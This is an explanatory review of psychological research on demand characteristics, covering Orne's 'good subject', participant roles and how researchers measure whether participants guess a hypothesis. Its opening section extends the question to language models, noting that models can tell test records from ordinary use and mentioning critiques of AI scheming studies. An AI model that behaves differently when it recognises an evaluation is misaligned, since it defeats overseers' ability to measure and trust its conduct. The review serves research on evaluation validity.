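# Do participants who guess an experiment's hypothesis behave differently? The human evidence and what it implies for AI models

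## What it means for a participant to know the hypothesis

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that let a participant work out what the researcher is testing or what response the researcher expects. A demand effect is a change in a participant's responses caused by those cues rather than by the treatment under study. Critics in psychology have long explained results away as demand effects, arguing that participants saw what the experimenter hoped to find and acted accordingly. This explanation rests on two claims, either of which can be true without the other: that participants guessed the hypothesis correctly, and that those who guessed it then acted on it.

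The question now also arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use well above chance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a complaint much like the psychologists', that researchers studying AI "scheming" (roughly, a model's pursuit of hidden aims) seem to design their fictional scenarios to encourage the bad behaviour they then report.

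### Orne's willing participants

The classic statement comes from *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), by Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher then at Harvard Medical School. Orne describes asking some casual acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, requesting five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?", while another group, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, tended to ask "Where?" when given the same request.

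Orne cared about this because he wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test that, he needed a task that people would refuse when wide awake. His colleague Thomas Menaker tried out some candidates. In one, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. They gave up their watches and were told that the experimenter would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, participants picked up a card after each sheet, and every card had instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They carried on for hours, and afterwards explained the exercise to themselves as an endurance test or something similar.

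Orne calls this work highly informal, with three or four people in each group. The participants followed explicit instructions; they did not guess a hypothesis and confirm it. If anything, they did the opposite, since the researchers expected them to quit, and a participant trying to prove the researchers right would have stopped. The sheets of sums are good evidence that people in experiments comply with requests and assume that the requests have a point, but they provide very little evidence about what people do when they guess the hypothesis correctly.

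Orne argues that student volunteers have a stake in an experiment's outcome because they think well of science and want their participation to be useful. Many ask at the end whether they ruined the experiment, and Orne takes them to be asking, in part, whether their behaviour showed what the experiment was designed to show. He calls a participant who tries to validate the hypothesis for this reason a "good subject". Good subjects treat the experiment as a problem to solve, using what Orne named demand characteristics, "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter and the laboratory, but Orne stresses the procedure. If a test is given twice with some treatment in between, he remarks, even the dullest student can see that the researcher expects a change.

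Orne also made qualifications that people often leave out when they cite him. He thought participants played the good subject largely without being conscious of it. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, adds that participants rarely deceive deliberately, and that being a "good" subject can mean several things, such as giving the answer an intelligent or healthy person would give. He also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who become fully conscious of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest", which may bias their behavior in the opposite direction. If he was right, participants who can state the hypothesis word for word are less of a concern than those who have picked up the purpose without being fully conscious of it.

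Orne's evidence at the time was mixed on this point. In an early hypnosis study, he found a particular effect only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. This suggests a strong link between knowing the hypothesis and behaving differently, but Orne recognised that a participant may work out the hypothesis afterwards from her own behaviour.

A second study, which Orne ran with Karl Scheibe, held the treatment constant and varied the cues. Everyone spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with ice water, a sandwich and some optional sums. One group was given the cues of a sensory deprivation experiment, including release forms and a red panic button. The other group, of ten people, had no button and was told they were controls. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the direction he predicted, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold. The cues seem to have mattered,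 if we can trust so small a study, but the comparison doesn't show why. Participants may have inferred the hypothesis and acted to support it, or the panic button may simply have made them nervous.

### From cue to behaviour

To put a result down to demand by way of a correct guess, a critic has to make good on a whole series of claims:

1. The study contains cues to the hypothesis.
2. The participant forms a belief about the hypothesis.
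3. The belief is correct, including the direction of the effect.
4. The participant wants to act on it.
5. The participant is able to.
6. The response changes as a result.

In the chapter *The Person Behind the Look*, Rosnow and Rosenthal give a shorter version in which the participant must be receptive to the cues, motivated to comply and able to comply. A later review, *Research Artifacts and the Social Psychology of Psychological Experiments*, treats each step as more or less likely.

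In *Evidence for mood-dependent attentional processing in asthma*, participants listened to Barber's *Adagio for Strings* for eight minutes while reading statements about sadness and loneliness, and filled in a mood questionnaire before and after. If a participant's mood score dropped, she may have become sadder, or she may have guessed what the researcher wanted and answered accordingly.

Participants certainly get cues to the hypothesis, since their mood is measured before and after the music, as in Orne's example of a test given twice. A researcher could remove many of these cues by measuring mood only once, after the music, and having a colleague do it somewhere else. In *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task is affected by mood-related arousal*, the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the study compared two moods, and the experimenter did not know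 which music participants were hearing.

Even when the cues are obvious, the student may form no belief about the hypothesis. She may have an essay due and tick the boxes without wondering what they are for. Orne found this "inconceivable" in somebody who knows she is in an experiment. That seems too strong to me, because undergraduates who take part for course credit may not think about the study's purpose.

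 Corneille and Lush (2022), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, are less sure, and allow for participants with no hypothesis at all.

A participant may also form a wrong belief about the hypothesis. *Interrelationships between negative mood and clinical constructs* reports a mood experiment at the University of Sussex in which the consent form described the study to 59 psychology undergraduates as being about music comprehension, memory and personality. A student who believed this might spend the session trying to memorise the tune. Another might guess that the study was about mood but wrongly conclude that the researcher expected the music to comfort people.

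If she instead guesses correctly, she may still answer honestly, because she doesn't care how the study turns out or because she thinks a false report wouldn't help science. Or she may want to help but be unable to. For example, if she marked the lowest possible mood before the music, she cannot mark a lower one after it. *The Person Behind the Look* rates this obstacle as probably the least important, since few researchers would design a study in which participants cannot respond as predicted.

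The critic could also be wrong because the music has already made the student sad. She guesses the hypothesis correctly, wants to help and has room on the scale to adjust her score, but she would have marked the same score if she had never thought of the hypothesis. A demand effect is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without the cues, so in her case it is zero.

Even when many participants guess the hypothesis, the group average may move only a little. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants guess correctly, half of those want to help, and all who want to help can. If each of these 20 people shifts their answers by half a standard deviation (SD), the group average moves by only 0.1 SD. If ten of the other correct guessers shift equally far in the opposite direction, it moves by 0.05 SD. This calculation applies only if cues work solely through correct beliefs,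 which Orne, for one, did not think.

Effect sizes, usually written *d* or *g*, express a difference in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out scores are. By convention, an effect of about 0.2 is small. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports an average effect of *g* = 0.21, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.31. On a mood scale with an SD of 10 points, that is a shift of about two points, with an interval from roughly one to three.

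In random assignment, chance decides which condition each participant gets, as when the Sussex experimenter drew lots, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. But participants are not randomly assigned to guess the hypothesis. Those who guess it may be more attentive than the others, or may have taken more psychology courses, and either difference could affect their responses.

### Three things a participant might know

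When a critic says that participants "knew what was going on", the participants may have known only that they were in a study. *The Person Behind the Look* recounts an experiment in which Irwin Silverman tested whether that knowledge matters. He randomly assigned students to groups that read a 250-word argument for giving lectures to large classes by closed-circuit television. Students who were told that they were "subjects in an experiment" were easier to persuade than the others. So knowing that one is in a study can change behaviour, although some of the students may also have inferred that the researcher wanted the passage to persuade them.

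That inference would be knowledge of the expected response, which a participant needs in order to comply. She can have it without knowing the scientific hypothesis. In the asthma study, participants heard sad music before a computer task, and the researchers wanted to know whether a depressed mood draws attention towards threats to health. A participant could realise that the music was meant to make her sad without knowing how the researchers expected her to perform on the task.

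Hypothesis awareness means having a correct belief about what the researcher predicts, including the direction of the effect. A participant who believes only that the study "was about mood and attention" is not aware of the hypothesis, because they have no predicted result to confirm.

Corneille and Lush use the term more loosely. They count a participant as aware if her expectations agree with the hypothesis, whether or not she realises that the experimenter holds it. A student who believes that sad music makes people sad would qualify even if she never thought about the researcher. Her expectation might still affect how she feels, but she isn't trying to help anyone, so it would be odd to call her a good subject.

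A related confusion arose in research on evaluative conditioning, in which experimenters pair a neutral item, such as a nonsense syllable, with pleasant or unpleasant words and then ask people how much they like the item. As Corneille and Lush recount, Chester Insko and William Oakes argued in 1966 that noticing the pairings differs from realising that the experimenter wants a conditioning effect. Someone can learn that a syllable always came with pleasant words without guessing how the experimenter wants them to rate it.

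### What participants do with a belief

Corneille and Lush propose a model with three levels. At the first, participants are aware of the hypothesis, are mistaken about it, or have none in mind. At the second, those who hold a belief about the hypothesis either comply with it or react against it. The third level is how they do so, and the sad-music student could do it in three ways. She can fake, ticking "sad" while feeling fine. She can imagine, deliberately dwelling on something miserable until she feels sad. Or she can exercise what the model calls phenomenological control, producing the feeling to fit her expectation without realising it, so that the sadness seems to come over her. Corneille and Lush think the same ability lies behind responses to hypnotic suggestion.

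Only the faker misreports her mood. In the other two cases the participant really is sad, and the researcher's mistake is to attribute the effect of her expectations to the music. Calling a result a demand effect therefore does not imply that participants were pretending. The mistake matters if the researcher is testing a theory of how music affects emotion, but not if the question is only whether the session lowers mood.

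Under this model, a result that fits the hypothesis is also poor evidence that anybody guessed it. The student who wrongly thinks the researcher expects the music to comfort her reports a better mood if she wants to help, which weakens the result. If she wants to be difficult, she reports a worse mood, as the true hypothesis predicts.

Corneille and Lush offer their model as a way of organising knowledge, and they say that researchers have yet to investigate most of the routes through it.

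The second level includes only compliance and reaction, so a participant who knows the hypothesis but doesn't act on it has no obvious place there. *The Person Behind the Look* still accounts for such a participant, who picks up the cues, doesn't want to comply or spoil the study, and responds as she would have anyway. She comes close to what psychologists call the faithful subject, one of several roles they have proposed alongside Orne's good subject.

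## The four participant roles and how they were tested

In the 1960s, psychologists proposed several roles that a participant might play in an experiment. Later reviews concentrated on four: the good, faithful, negativistic and apprehensive subject. Each role comes with a prediction about what a participant will do once she has guessed the hypothesis.

The four roles predict different behaviour in a conformity study, where a participant hears other people give an answer before giving her own. She may realise that the researcher expects her to go along with the group. If so, a good subject goes along to help the researcher. An apprehensive subject mainly wants the researcher to think well of her, so she may stick to her own answer to avoid looking weak. A negativistic subject also sticks to her own answer, but to spoil the result. A faithful subject follows the instructions and answers as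 she would have done anyway.

### Who proposed the roles

Orne, who proposed the good subject role, thought participants care about their self-image but "seem even more concerned with the utility of their performance". Milton Rosenberg gave more weight to self-image in *When dissonance fails* (1965). He argued that participants expect a psychologist to assess their abilities or mental health, so many feel "evaluation apprehension", an "anxiety-toned concern" to win a good evaluation or at least avoid a bad one. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) lists some questions these participants ask, such as "Did I react the same as most people do?"

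Joseph Masling (1966) described participants who know what the researcher expects and deliberately do something else, which he called the "screw you effect". Fenton (1971), in *Subjects' Attitudes Toward Psychological Research as a Determinant of Experimental Results*, retells an anecdote about such a participant. She could repeat either a task judging weights or a less pleasant one tasting bitter solutions. She disliked psychologists and attempts to control behaviour, and explained, "I chose tastes because I knew you wanted me to pick the weights".

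Samuel Fillenbaum (1966) coined the term "faithful subject" for someone who tries to follow the instructions whatever she suspects. A passive faithful subject isn't very interested in the experiment and does as she is told. An active one wants to help science, as the good subject does, but thinks the way to help is to respond honestly.

| Role | Proposed by | Usual motive | Predicted response after a correct guess |
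|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Orne | Helping the researcher or science | Towards the hypothesis |
| Faithful | Fillenbaum | Following instructions, or being honest | No change |
| Negativistic | Masling | Resentment of the researcher or the study | Away from the hypothesis |
| Apprehensive | Rosenberg | Being judged well | Whichever direction looks better |

The apprehensive role, in the last row, differs in kind from the others, as Flay (1972) points out in *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments*. The good, faithful and negativistic roles describe what a participant does relative to the hypothesis, whatever her reasons. Apprehension is a reason, and it could lead her to take any of those three roles. In a study of generosity, for example, an apprehensive participant who guesses that the researcher expects people to give more will probably give more, as a good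 subject would. Only a study in which helping the researcher and looking good require different behaviour can separate the two motives.

### What participants say about their motives

To study participants' motives, Rosnow and Leona Aiken asked 88 psychology students to rate how similar various situations were to one another, including being a subject in a psychology experiment. Some of the situations involved helping (giving anonymously to charity, working free as a laboratory assistant), some involved obedience (not arguing with the professor), and some involved being judged (a final exam, a job interview). The students rated being a subject as most similar to the helping situations, although Rosnow and Rosenthal think that obedience and worry about being judged were also motives.

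Other surveys give less support to Orne's view. Flay cites one by Jackson and Pollard, who found that half of the volunteers for a sensory deprivation experiment came out of curiosity, 21% for the money and only 7% to help science. He also cites a survey at New York University, where students had to take part in experiments. About 40% of them expressed unfavourable attitudes, ranging from annoyance to fear, and 37% said they would not have taken part voluntarily. Many students therefore had a reason to be negativistic, though an annoyed student may rush through the task without thinking about the hypothesis.

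To measure the roles directly, Flay gave 140 students 60 statements about psychology and about how they behave as participants, then looked for groups of statements that students tended to answer alike. The statements about being good and being negativistic formed a single group, as expected if they were opposite ends of one scale. Faithfulness and evaluation apprehension each formed a separate group. This suggests that students can tell the roles apart when they describe themselves, but it is not evidence that they play those roles in experiments.

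### Rosenberg's two experiments in one

Rosenberg's own evidence came from a dispute about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In an earlier study, Cohen had paid participants $0.50, $1, $5 or $10 to write an essay supporting a position they opposed. Those paid the least changed their opinions the most. According to dissonance theory, participants paid $10 could tell themselves they wrote the essay for the money, but those paid $0.50 had less of an excuse and so came to believe what they wrote.

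Rosenberg suspected that the larger payments had made participants wary. Ten dollars was a lot for one essay, so they may have concluded that the researcher was testing something else, perhaps whether money could buy their opinions. If so, they would have had a reason to report no change in their opinions. He therefore repeated the study, presenting the essay and the opinion questionnaire as two unrelated experiments. According to Fenton, the pattern reversed, and participants who were paid more changed their opinions more.

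If Rosenberg was right, the well-paid participants in Cohen's study had the wrong idea about what it was testing, and acting on that idea happened to move the data in the direction the dissonance hypothesis predicted. So Rosenberg's experiment is evidence that participants' beliefs about a study can bias its results, but not that participants act on a correct guess. It is also inconclusive about anxiety, since separating the essay from the questionnaire could have changed other things, such as how vividly participants remembered the essay when they gave their opinions.

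### Helping against looking good

In *The cooperative subject* (1970), Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose reported the first experiment to set the wish to help the experimenter against the wish to look good. Each required a different amount of work from participants. In the crucial condition, as Rosnow and Rosenthal describe it, participants received cues about what the experimenter expected, along with cues that behaving that way would reflect badly on them on an important psychological trait. The participants chose to look good rather than do what the experimenter expected.

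These participants had the cues they needed to help confirm the hypothesis, but they preferred to protect their image. This is strong evidence against the view that participants will do whatever confirms the hypothesis. But most experiments do not force this choice. A participant who won't embarrass herself to support the hypothesis may still tick a slightly higher number on a mood scale, where helping doesn't threaten her image.

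The outcome of such a contest must also depend on how strong the researchers make each cue. Telling participants that a response is a sign of mental illness would presumably put off more of them than telling them it is a sign of impatience. This may be one reason why later experiments disagreed. John Adair and B. S. Schachter argued that the original finding was an artifact of how the researchers had run the study. In their modified replication, participants followed the cues to the hypothesis over the cues about evaluation. Another team then challenged that result and again found that participants preferred to look good. Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that several motives are probably at work, which seems right. There may be no general answer to which motive is stronger, because the result depends on the strength of the cues.

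### Participants who know what the researcher wants

Other experiments looked at how many participants comply when they know what is expected. In one, Holmes used verbal conditioning, in which the experimenter rewards certain kinds of verbal response, for instance by saying "good". He judged 30 participants to be aware of what was going on, and according to Fenton all of them could say what was expected of them. Only 14 consistently gave the expected responses.

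About half complied, but it is hard to say which role the other 16 were playing. Some may have been defying the experimenter, others ignoring him, and a few may have complied some of the time. The 14 who complied are also hard to interpret, because a participant who keeps earning rewards has more opportunity to notice what earns them.

Cowan and Komorita (1968) compared the opinions participants reported with what participants thought the experimenter wanted. Everyone read a persuasive message and then filled in the same questionnaire. Half used it to report their own opinions, and the other half used it to report what they thought the experimenter expected. Scores were higher in the second group, so on average participants thought the experimenter wanted more agreement than they themselves expressed. Those reporting their own opinions may still have shifted their answers partway to please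 him, but testing this would require a group with no idea of his expectations.

Fenton wanted to know which participants comply. He measured students' attitudes to psychological research, then gave them a message in favour of vivisection, with a questionnaire before and after it about their opinions. All groups shifted towards the message's position, but students with more positive attitudes to research shifted further. He had predicted this because he thought people who value research are more willing to do what the researcher wants.

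A simpler explanation is that people who value research are more easily persuaded by an argument for animal research. Attitudes to research had no significant correlation with opinions about vivisection beforehand, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But two people can begin with the same opinion and still differ in how convincing they find a new argument for it. A message on a topic unrelated to research, such as road building, would have been a better test.

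### Deceived participants and the faithful role

The faithful subject is difficult to test for because the role predicts no difference in behavior. Fillenbaum deceived some participants in one experiment, told them about the deception, and then compared them in a second experiment with participants who had not been deceived. If people act on their suspicions, the deceived participants should have behaved differently. Flay reports that the deception did not affect their performance.

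The argument assumes that deception makes people suspicious, which a review by Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) supports. But a student who thinks "they're probably lying to me again" still doesn't know the hypothesis, so she may behave normally even if she would gladly have helped or hindered the experimenter had she known it. Fillenbaum's null result is therefore much better evidence about the effects of distrust than about the effects of guessing the hypothesis correctly.

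Cook, Bean, Calder and colleagues (1970), in *Demand characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject*, came closer to the right test. In their first study, participants' history of experiments changed their general attitudes towards experiments but not their performance. In the second, they tried to vary suspicion in a setting where participants could easily guess the hypothesis, and found no bias in the condition where they presumed suspicion was greatest. However, they identified two kinds of experimental history that may cause bias, and found that experiencing deception has different effects from knowing that it happens.

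By contrast, *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a paper on deception in experimental economics, lists Silverman and colleagues (1970) and Christensen (1977) among those who found that deceiving people changed their later behaviour, although Flay describes the effect in the Silverman study as weak. Researchers have also compared suspicious participants with trusting ones, without trying to make anyone suspicious. Fillenbaum and Frey found no significant difference between them, while Stricker, Messick and Jackson found striking differences. In these comparisons, suspicious people may also differ from trusting people in other ways, such as intelligence or the desire to please the experimenter, so suspicion may not be the cause of even a striking difference.

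Flay adds that deception may annoy some participants and make others anxious not to look like dupes who failed to spot the hypothesis. If these reactions push the results in opposite directions, a study could find no average effect even though hardly anybody was behaving faithfully.

### Was it defiance?

The case for the negativistic subject relies heavily on experiments in which obvious pressure backfired. Jack Brehm, for example, studied what he called reactance, or people's resistance to pressure on their freedom to choose. He and a colleague found that participants changed their opinions less when attempts to persuade them were too blatant. In other studies, participants conformed less once they learned that the study was about conformity.

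These results show that making the expected response obvious can reduce it, but not that participants wanted to ruin the study. A participant who wants to seem independent rather than gullible will resist blatant persuasion even if she likes the researcher. Monte Page considered a small group in his conditioning studies negativistic because they knew which response was rewarded and didn't give it, but they too may have been trying to look good.

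Seetahul and Greitemeyer found something similar in the more recent controversy over violent video games. Habitual players played down their aggression when they thought researchers were testing for a link between the games and aggression. Because they were reacting against the presumed hypothesis, their behavior fits the negativistic role. It also fits the apprehensive role, since few people want to be thought aggressive. A third possibility, which none of the four roles captures very well, is that the players were defending their hobby. They may have cared a good deal about what the study would conclude but not about what the researcher thought of them.

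### Two reviews and their standards

Stephen Weber and Thomas Cook (1972) reviewed the evidence for all four roles in *Subject effects in laboratory research*. According to Flay, they asked whether another role could explain each result equally well. By this standard, the evidence for both the good subject and the negativistic subject was weak. Apprehension could explain nearly all the studies that seemed to support the good subject. Weber and Cook found evidence for the faithful subject only in limited circumstances, for example when participants did not know the hypothesis, did not find the experiment very involving and had no reason to worry about being judged. This evidence therefore reveals little about what participants do after a correct guess.

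Weber and Cook thought there was widespread evidence for the apprehensive subject, but they warned that the idea is hard to falsify. In a crude persuasion study, for example, participants who keep their opinions may want to look independent and those who change them may want to look flexible, so either result fits the idea. The idea is more useful where it is clear which response looks better, as in a test of ability.

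Christensen (1981) was harsher in *Positive Self-Presentation*. He reviewed the attempts to validate the four roles and concluded that none of the roles, including the apprehensive subject, had conclusive support. He proposed replacing them with a single motive, positive self-presentation, the desire to make a good impression. He cited research showing that people do try to make good impressions, then reexamined the studies of participants' motives and argued that this motive could account for their findings.

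One motive is simpler than four roles, but Christensen seems to hold his own proposal to a lower standard than its rivals. He faults the roles for lacking conclusive support, yet his case for self-presentation is largely that it can explain existing results. That is unsurprising, because a participant can make a good impression by being helpful, by being honest or by refusing to be pushed around. Weber and Cook's complaint about apprehension also applies to self-presentation.

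A researcher could test the self-presentation idea by describing an experiment to a separate group before running it and asking them which response would make a participant look best. Self-presentation would predict that participants' responses shift in that direction, and the experiment could show that they don't.

### How opposed reactions cancel

If participants who guess the hypothesis react in different ways, the average shift can be a poor guide to how many of them reacted. Suppose that 30% of participants shift their responses by half an SD towards the hypothesis, 20% shift theirs by the same amount away from it, and the rest don't shift at all. The average moves by 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05 SD. Half of the participants have changed their responses, but few researchers would notice such a small change in the average.

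The spread of responses changes by more. The variance (the square of the SD) was 1 before anybody shifted. The shifts have a variance of 0.50 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.1225. If people's shifts are unrelated to the scores they would otherwise have had, the two variances add up to 1.1225. The new SD is the square root of this, about 1.06, so the spread has grown by about 6%.

If instead 10% of participants shift by half an SD towards the hypothesis and nobody shifts the other way, the average still moves by 0.05 SD, but the spread grows by only about 1%. A researcher who looked only at the averages could not tell these two studies apart, so the spread is worth checking too.

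The check would need about 2,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference in spread, assuming normally distributed scores and a 5% significance threshold. The experiments on participant roles were far smaller. A wider spread would also be ambiguous, because it can arise when everyone shifts in the same direction but some people shift much further than others.

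The spread of scores may even shrink if the people who react against the hypothesis would otherwise have had extreme scores. Suppose habitual players of violent games would have reported the most aggression, but they understate it while everyone else answers normally. Their scores move towards the middle, and the group looks more uniform. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare players with non-players, or measure aggression beforehand in a setting that gave no hint of the hypothesis.

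## Questionnaires after the experiment: how many participants guess correctly

A participant can only play the good or the negativistic subject if she has some idea of what the researcher expects. Researchers usually check for this by questioning participants at the end of the study, which psychologists call post-experimental inquiry. The share found to have guessed the hypothesis depends heavily on how researchers ask and which answers they count as correct.

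### Ways of asking

The simplest method is an open question, such as "What do you think this study was about?" This doesn't reveal the hypothesis, but the answers are often vague, and somebody has to decide which are right. The wording may also affect how hard people try. In *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition*, the researchers asked participants what they thought the purpose of the task was and invited them to type "unsure" if they didn't know. Someone with a half-formed idea might well type "unsure" instead of describing it.

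A funnelled debriefing starts with an open question and moves on to more specific ones. Currie, Giannaccini and Bach (2024), in *Sonic Sleight of Hand*, used one in experiments on how sound affects the way people see a robot move. Participants watched a robot's hand reach forward or draw back, then judged where it had vanished. The robot's sound stopped 100 milliseconds before or after the movement did. The researchers expected that the hand would seem to travel further when the sound lasted longer.

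At the end, the experimenters asked participants to guess the hypothesis in their own words. They then asked what, if anything, had differed between trials apart from the direction of the movement. They revealed that they had varied the sound only after these two questions, and then asked which feature of it had changed. The order matters because anyone who learns that the sound varied can easily come up with a hypothesis about sound. An answer to the first question is therefore better evidence of what a participant was thinking during the task.

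In a forced-choice question, participants pick the hypothesis from a list. This spares researchers from interpreting vague answers, but it shows the correct hypothesis to people who would never have thought of it.

A fourth method is to ask participants how much they think they know about the hypothesis. Rubin (2016), in *The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale*, describes four statements that participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of them, as Rubin quotes it elsewhere, is "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research". The scale is quick and needs no coding, but it measures confidence, so a participant who is certain of the wrong hypothesis gets a high score.

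### Fifteen per cent or fifty

*A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full breakdown of the answers to an open question. The paper studies delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. In the third experiment, undergraduates in New Zealand chose repeatedly between a smaller sum of money now and NZ$1,000 later. Before one set of choices, they wrote about positive events in their own future (episodic future thinking). Before other sets, they wrote about past events or about things a person could buy for $1,000. They also made some choices without writing anything. Thinking about future events made them more willing to wait than they were at the start, while the other two writing tasks had no significant effect.

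The cues to the hypothesis were easy to notice. Every participant completed every condition, and as they chose between two sums, a reminder of the event or item appeared in red above them. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they thought the purpose and hypotheses were, and sorted 82 answers as follows.

| Answer | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only future thinking will reduce discounting | 12 | 15% |
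| Predictions the researchers held but the results did not bear out, such as that past events will reduce discounting too | 11 | 13% |
| The right research question, with no direction | 18 | 22% |
| Something about decisions over money, with no mention of the cues | 8 | 10% |
| A wrong hypothesis | 32 | 39% |
| Don't know | 1 | 1% |

Duff and colleagues report that 15% of participants identified the predicted effect. This seems too low because it leaves out the 11 people in the second row, who guessed that remembering past events would reduce discounting compared with no writing at all. The researchers had tentatively predicted the same thing. Their prediction was wrong, but demand effects depend on what participants think the researcher expects, so these 11 should count as aware of the hypothesis. Including them raises the figure to 28%.

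The 18 people in the third row are harder to classify. Hypothesis awareness requires a belief about the direction of the effect, and they didn't state one. But somebody who writes that the study was about "whether thinking about the future affects decisions about money" may have correctly guessed the direction without mentioning it. Including these people brings the figure to 50%. If everybody answered honestly, the true share probably lies between 28% and 50%, and a follow-up question about direction would have narrowed that range. With only 82 answers, sampling error alone could also move the 28% by about ten percentage points either way.

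Coders can also disagree about the same answer. In the attribute conditioning study, researchers paired items with healthy or unhealthy things to see whether people would then rate the items as healthier or less healthy. Two researchers independently judged whether each participant had understood the purpose. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each coder accepted about half the answers, they disagreed about roughly one participant in four. They settled these cases by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

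Coders agreed much more closely in *Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions Are Not Caused by Visual Processing*, where 64 blind and sighted participants rated odours that sometimes came back under a different label. Two of the researchers sorted the participants by how well they understood the study's rationale: 30 had no understanding, 13 had partial understanding and 21 had full understanding. The coders probably agreed because they were looking for something concrete. "Full understanding" meant noticing that the same odour had returned under a different label. A third of participants noticed this, but some of them may not have known how the researchers expected the labels to affect their ratings.

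A participant may also fail to notice the treatment. Currie and his colleagues rated their participants' answers independently and blind. Most participants did not identify the hypothesis, and most did not detect a difference in the robot's sound. This is unsurprising because the two versions of the sound differed by a fifth of a second. The result is weak evidence about studies with a more obvious treatment, such as eight minutes of sad music.

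### Students who were looking for the hypothesis

Many researchers avoid within-subjects designs, in which each participant goes through every condition, because they think participants will compare the conditions and work out what the study is about. To test this, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 72 psychology students both versions of three well-known problems and asked after each problem what the experimenter was predicting.

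In one problem, people choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version gives the results as lives saved and the other as deaths. Both versions offer equivalent options, but people tend to prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Of the students, 32% identified this hypothesis (95% confidence interval 21% to 43%).

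In another problem, people decide which of two parents should get custody of a child, or which should be denied it. The original researcher expected most people to name the same parent for both questions, because that parent had the more striking virtues and the more striking faults. Only 7% of the students identified this hypothesis. The last problem concerns two lotteries, one of which is clearly better until the experimenter merges some of the outcomes, which makes its advantage hard to see. Only 3% guessed the experimenter's prediction.

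These figures are low even though Lambdin and Shaffer marked generously. For example, they accepted "If rewording the question makes a difference in the choice", which doesn't say what the difference would be. Unlike most participants in ordinary experiments, the students had also read a short tutorial on what a hypothesis is and knew that they would have to guess one.

The students did understand the task. In a practice example, a stranger asks you to buy a raffle ticket, either after giving you a free drink or without giving you anything. The researchers had designed this example to be extremely easy, and 88% of the students identified the hypothesis.

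So a participant can see every condition and still have no idea what the researcher predicts. Seeing every condition may affect how many participants guess correctly, but Lambdin and Shaffer couldn't test this because they had no comparison group that guessed after seeing only one version of each problem. From one version, perhaps 32% of students would still have guessed the disease hypothesis, or perhaps hardly any would have.

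The choice of problems also affects how many participants guess correctly. All three hypotheses concern odd features of human judgment, and they are well known partly because the results surprised people. Many hypotheses in psychology are closer to common sense, like the one in the raffle example or the hypothesis that sad music makes people sad, and many more participants would probably guess those.

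Lambdin and Shaffer also asked members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, who should know these problems well, how transparent each one would be. Of the 46 who took part, 54% said the custody problem would be completely transparent, although only 7% of the students had identified its hypothesis. Once people know a hypothesis, they seem to find it hard to imagine missing it. A critic who says participants "must have seen through" a study also knows its hypothesis, so her impression is weak evidence that participants did.

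### Confident and wrong, hesitant and right

Students were also poor judges of their own guesses. They leaned confident about the custody problem, averaging 3.3 on a scale from 1 (extremely confident) to 7 (extremely unconfident), and a quarter called the problem completely transparent. One student wrongly thought that the disease problem was about how many people would die under the chosen programme, yet he was very confident and rated that problem completely transparent too. Rubin's scale would presumably have classed him as aware of the hypothesis.

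The opposite mistake appears in *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* (Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), which used Rubin's scale in one experiment. The researchers told 59 online participants to press the Q key whenever they saw the name of a fruit, then asked whether they had thought of particular fruits or of fruit in general. The researchers worried that participants might report thinking of particular fruits because they believed the study was about this. The average score on Rubin's scale was 2.70, well below the midpoint of 4, so the researchers concluded that demand characteristics did not explain their findings.

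They also asked an open question, and 23 of the 55 people who answered it gave some version of "I honestly have no idea". Another participant said twice that she had no idea, but also wondered whether the researchers wanted to know if people thought of fruit in general or more specifically, which was partly right. She would probably score low on Rubin's scale, but a tentative belief can still affect how somebody answers.

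An average of 2.70 is also compatible with a minority of participants being confident that they knew the hypothesis. The scores had an SD of 1.57, so if they were normally distributed, about a fifth of participants scored above 4. This estimate is rough because no one could score below 1.

Rubin surveyed many published studies that had used his scale and concluded that participants tend to be "not particularly aware" of research hypotheses. The scale measures how aware participants feel, so his survey can't provide a rate of correct guesses. An overall rate might not mean much, because it would largely depend on which hypotheses the researchers had chosen to test. In Lambdin and Shaffer's study, the share of the same 72 students who guessed correctly ranged from 3% to 88%, depending on the hypothesis.

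### Picking the answer from a list

Forced-choice questions raise a different problem, because participants can work out the answer from the question itself. Suppose the researchers in a sad-music study ask participants whether the music was supposed to make them sadder, happier or neither. Nearly everyone will pick "sadder", including people who never wondered about it until they read the question. People who had never taken part would pick it too. As Corneille and Lush recount, the psychologist Daryl Bem showed in 1967 that observers who had only the instructions and materials from a cognitive dissonance study could predict how its participants responded.

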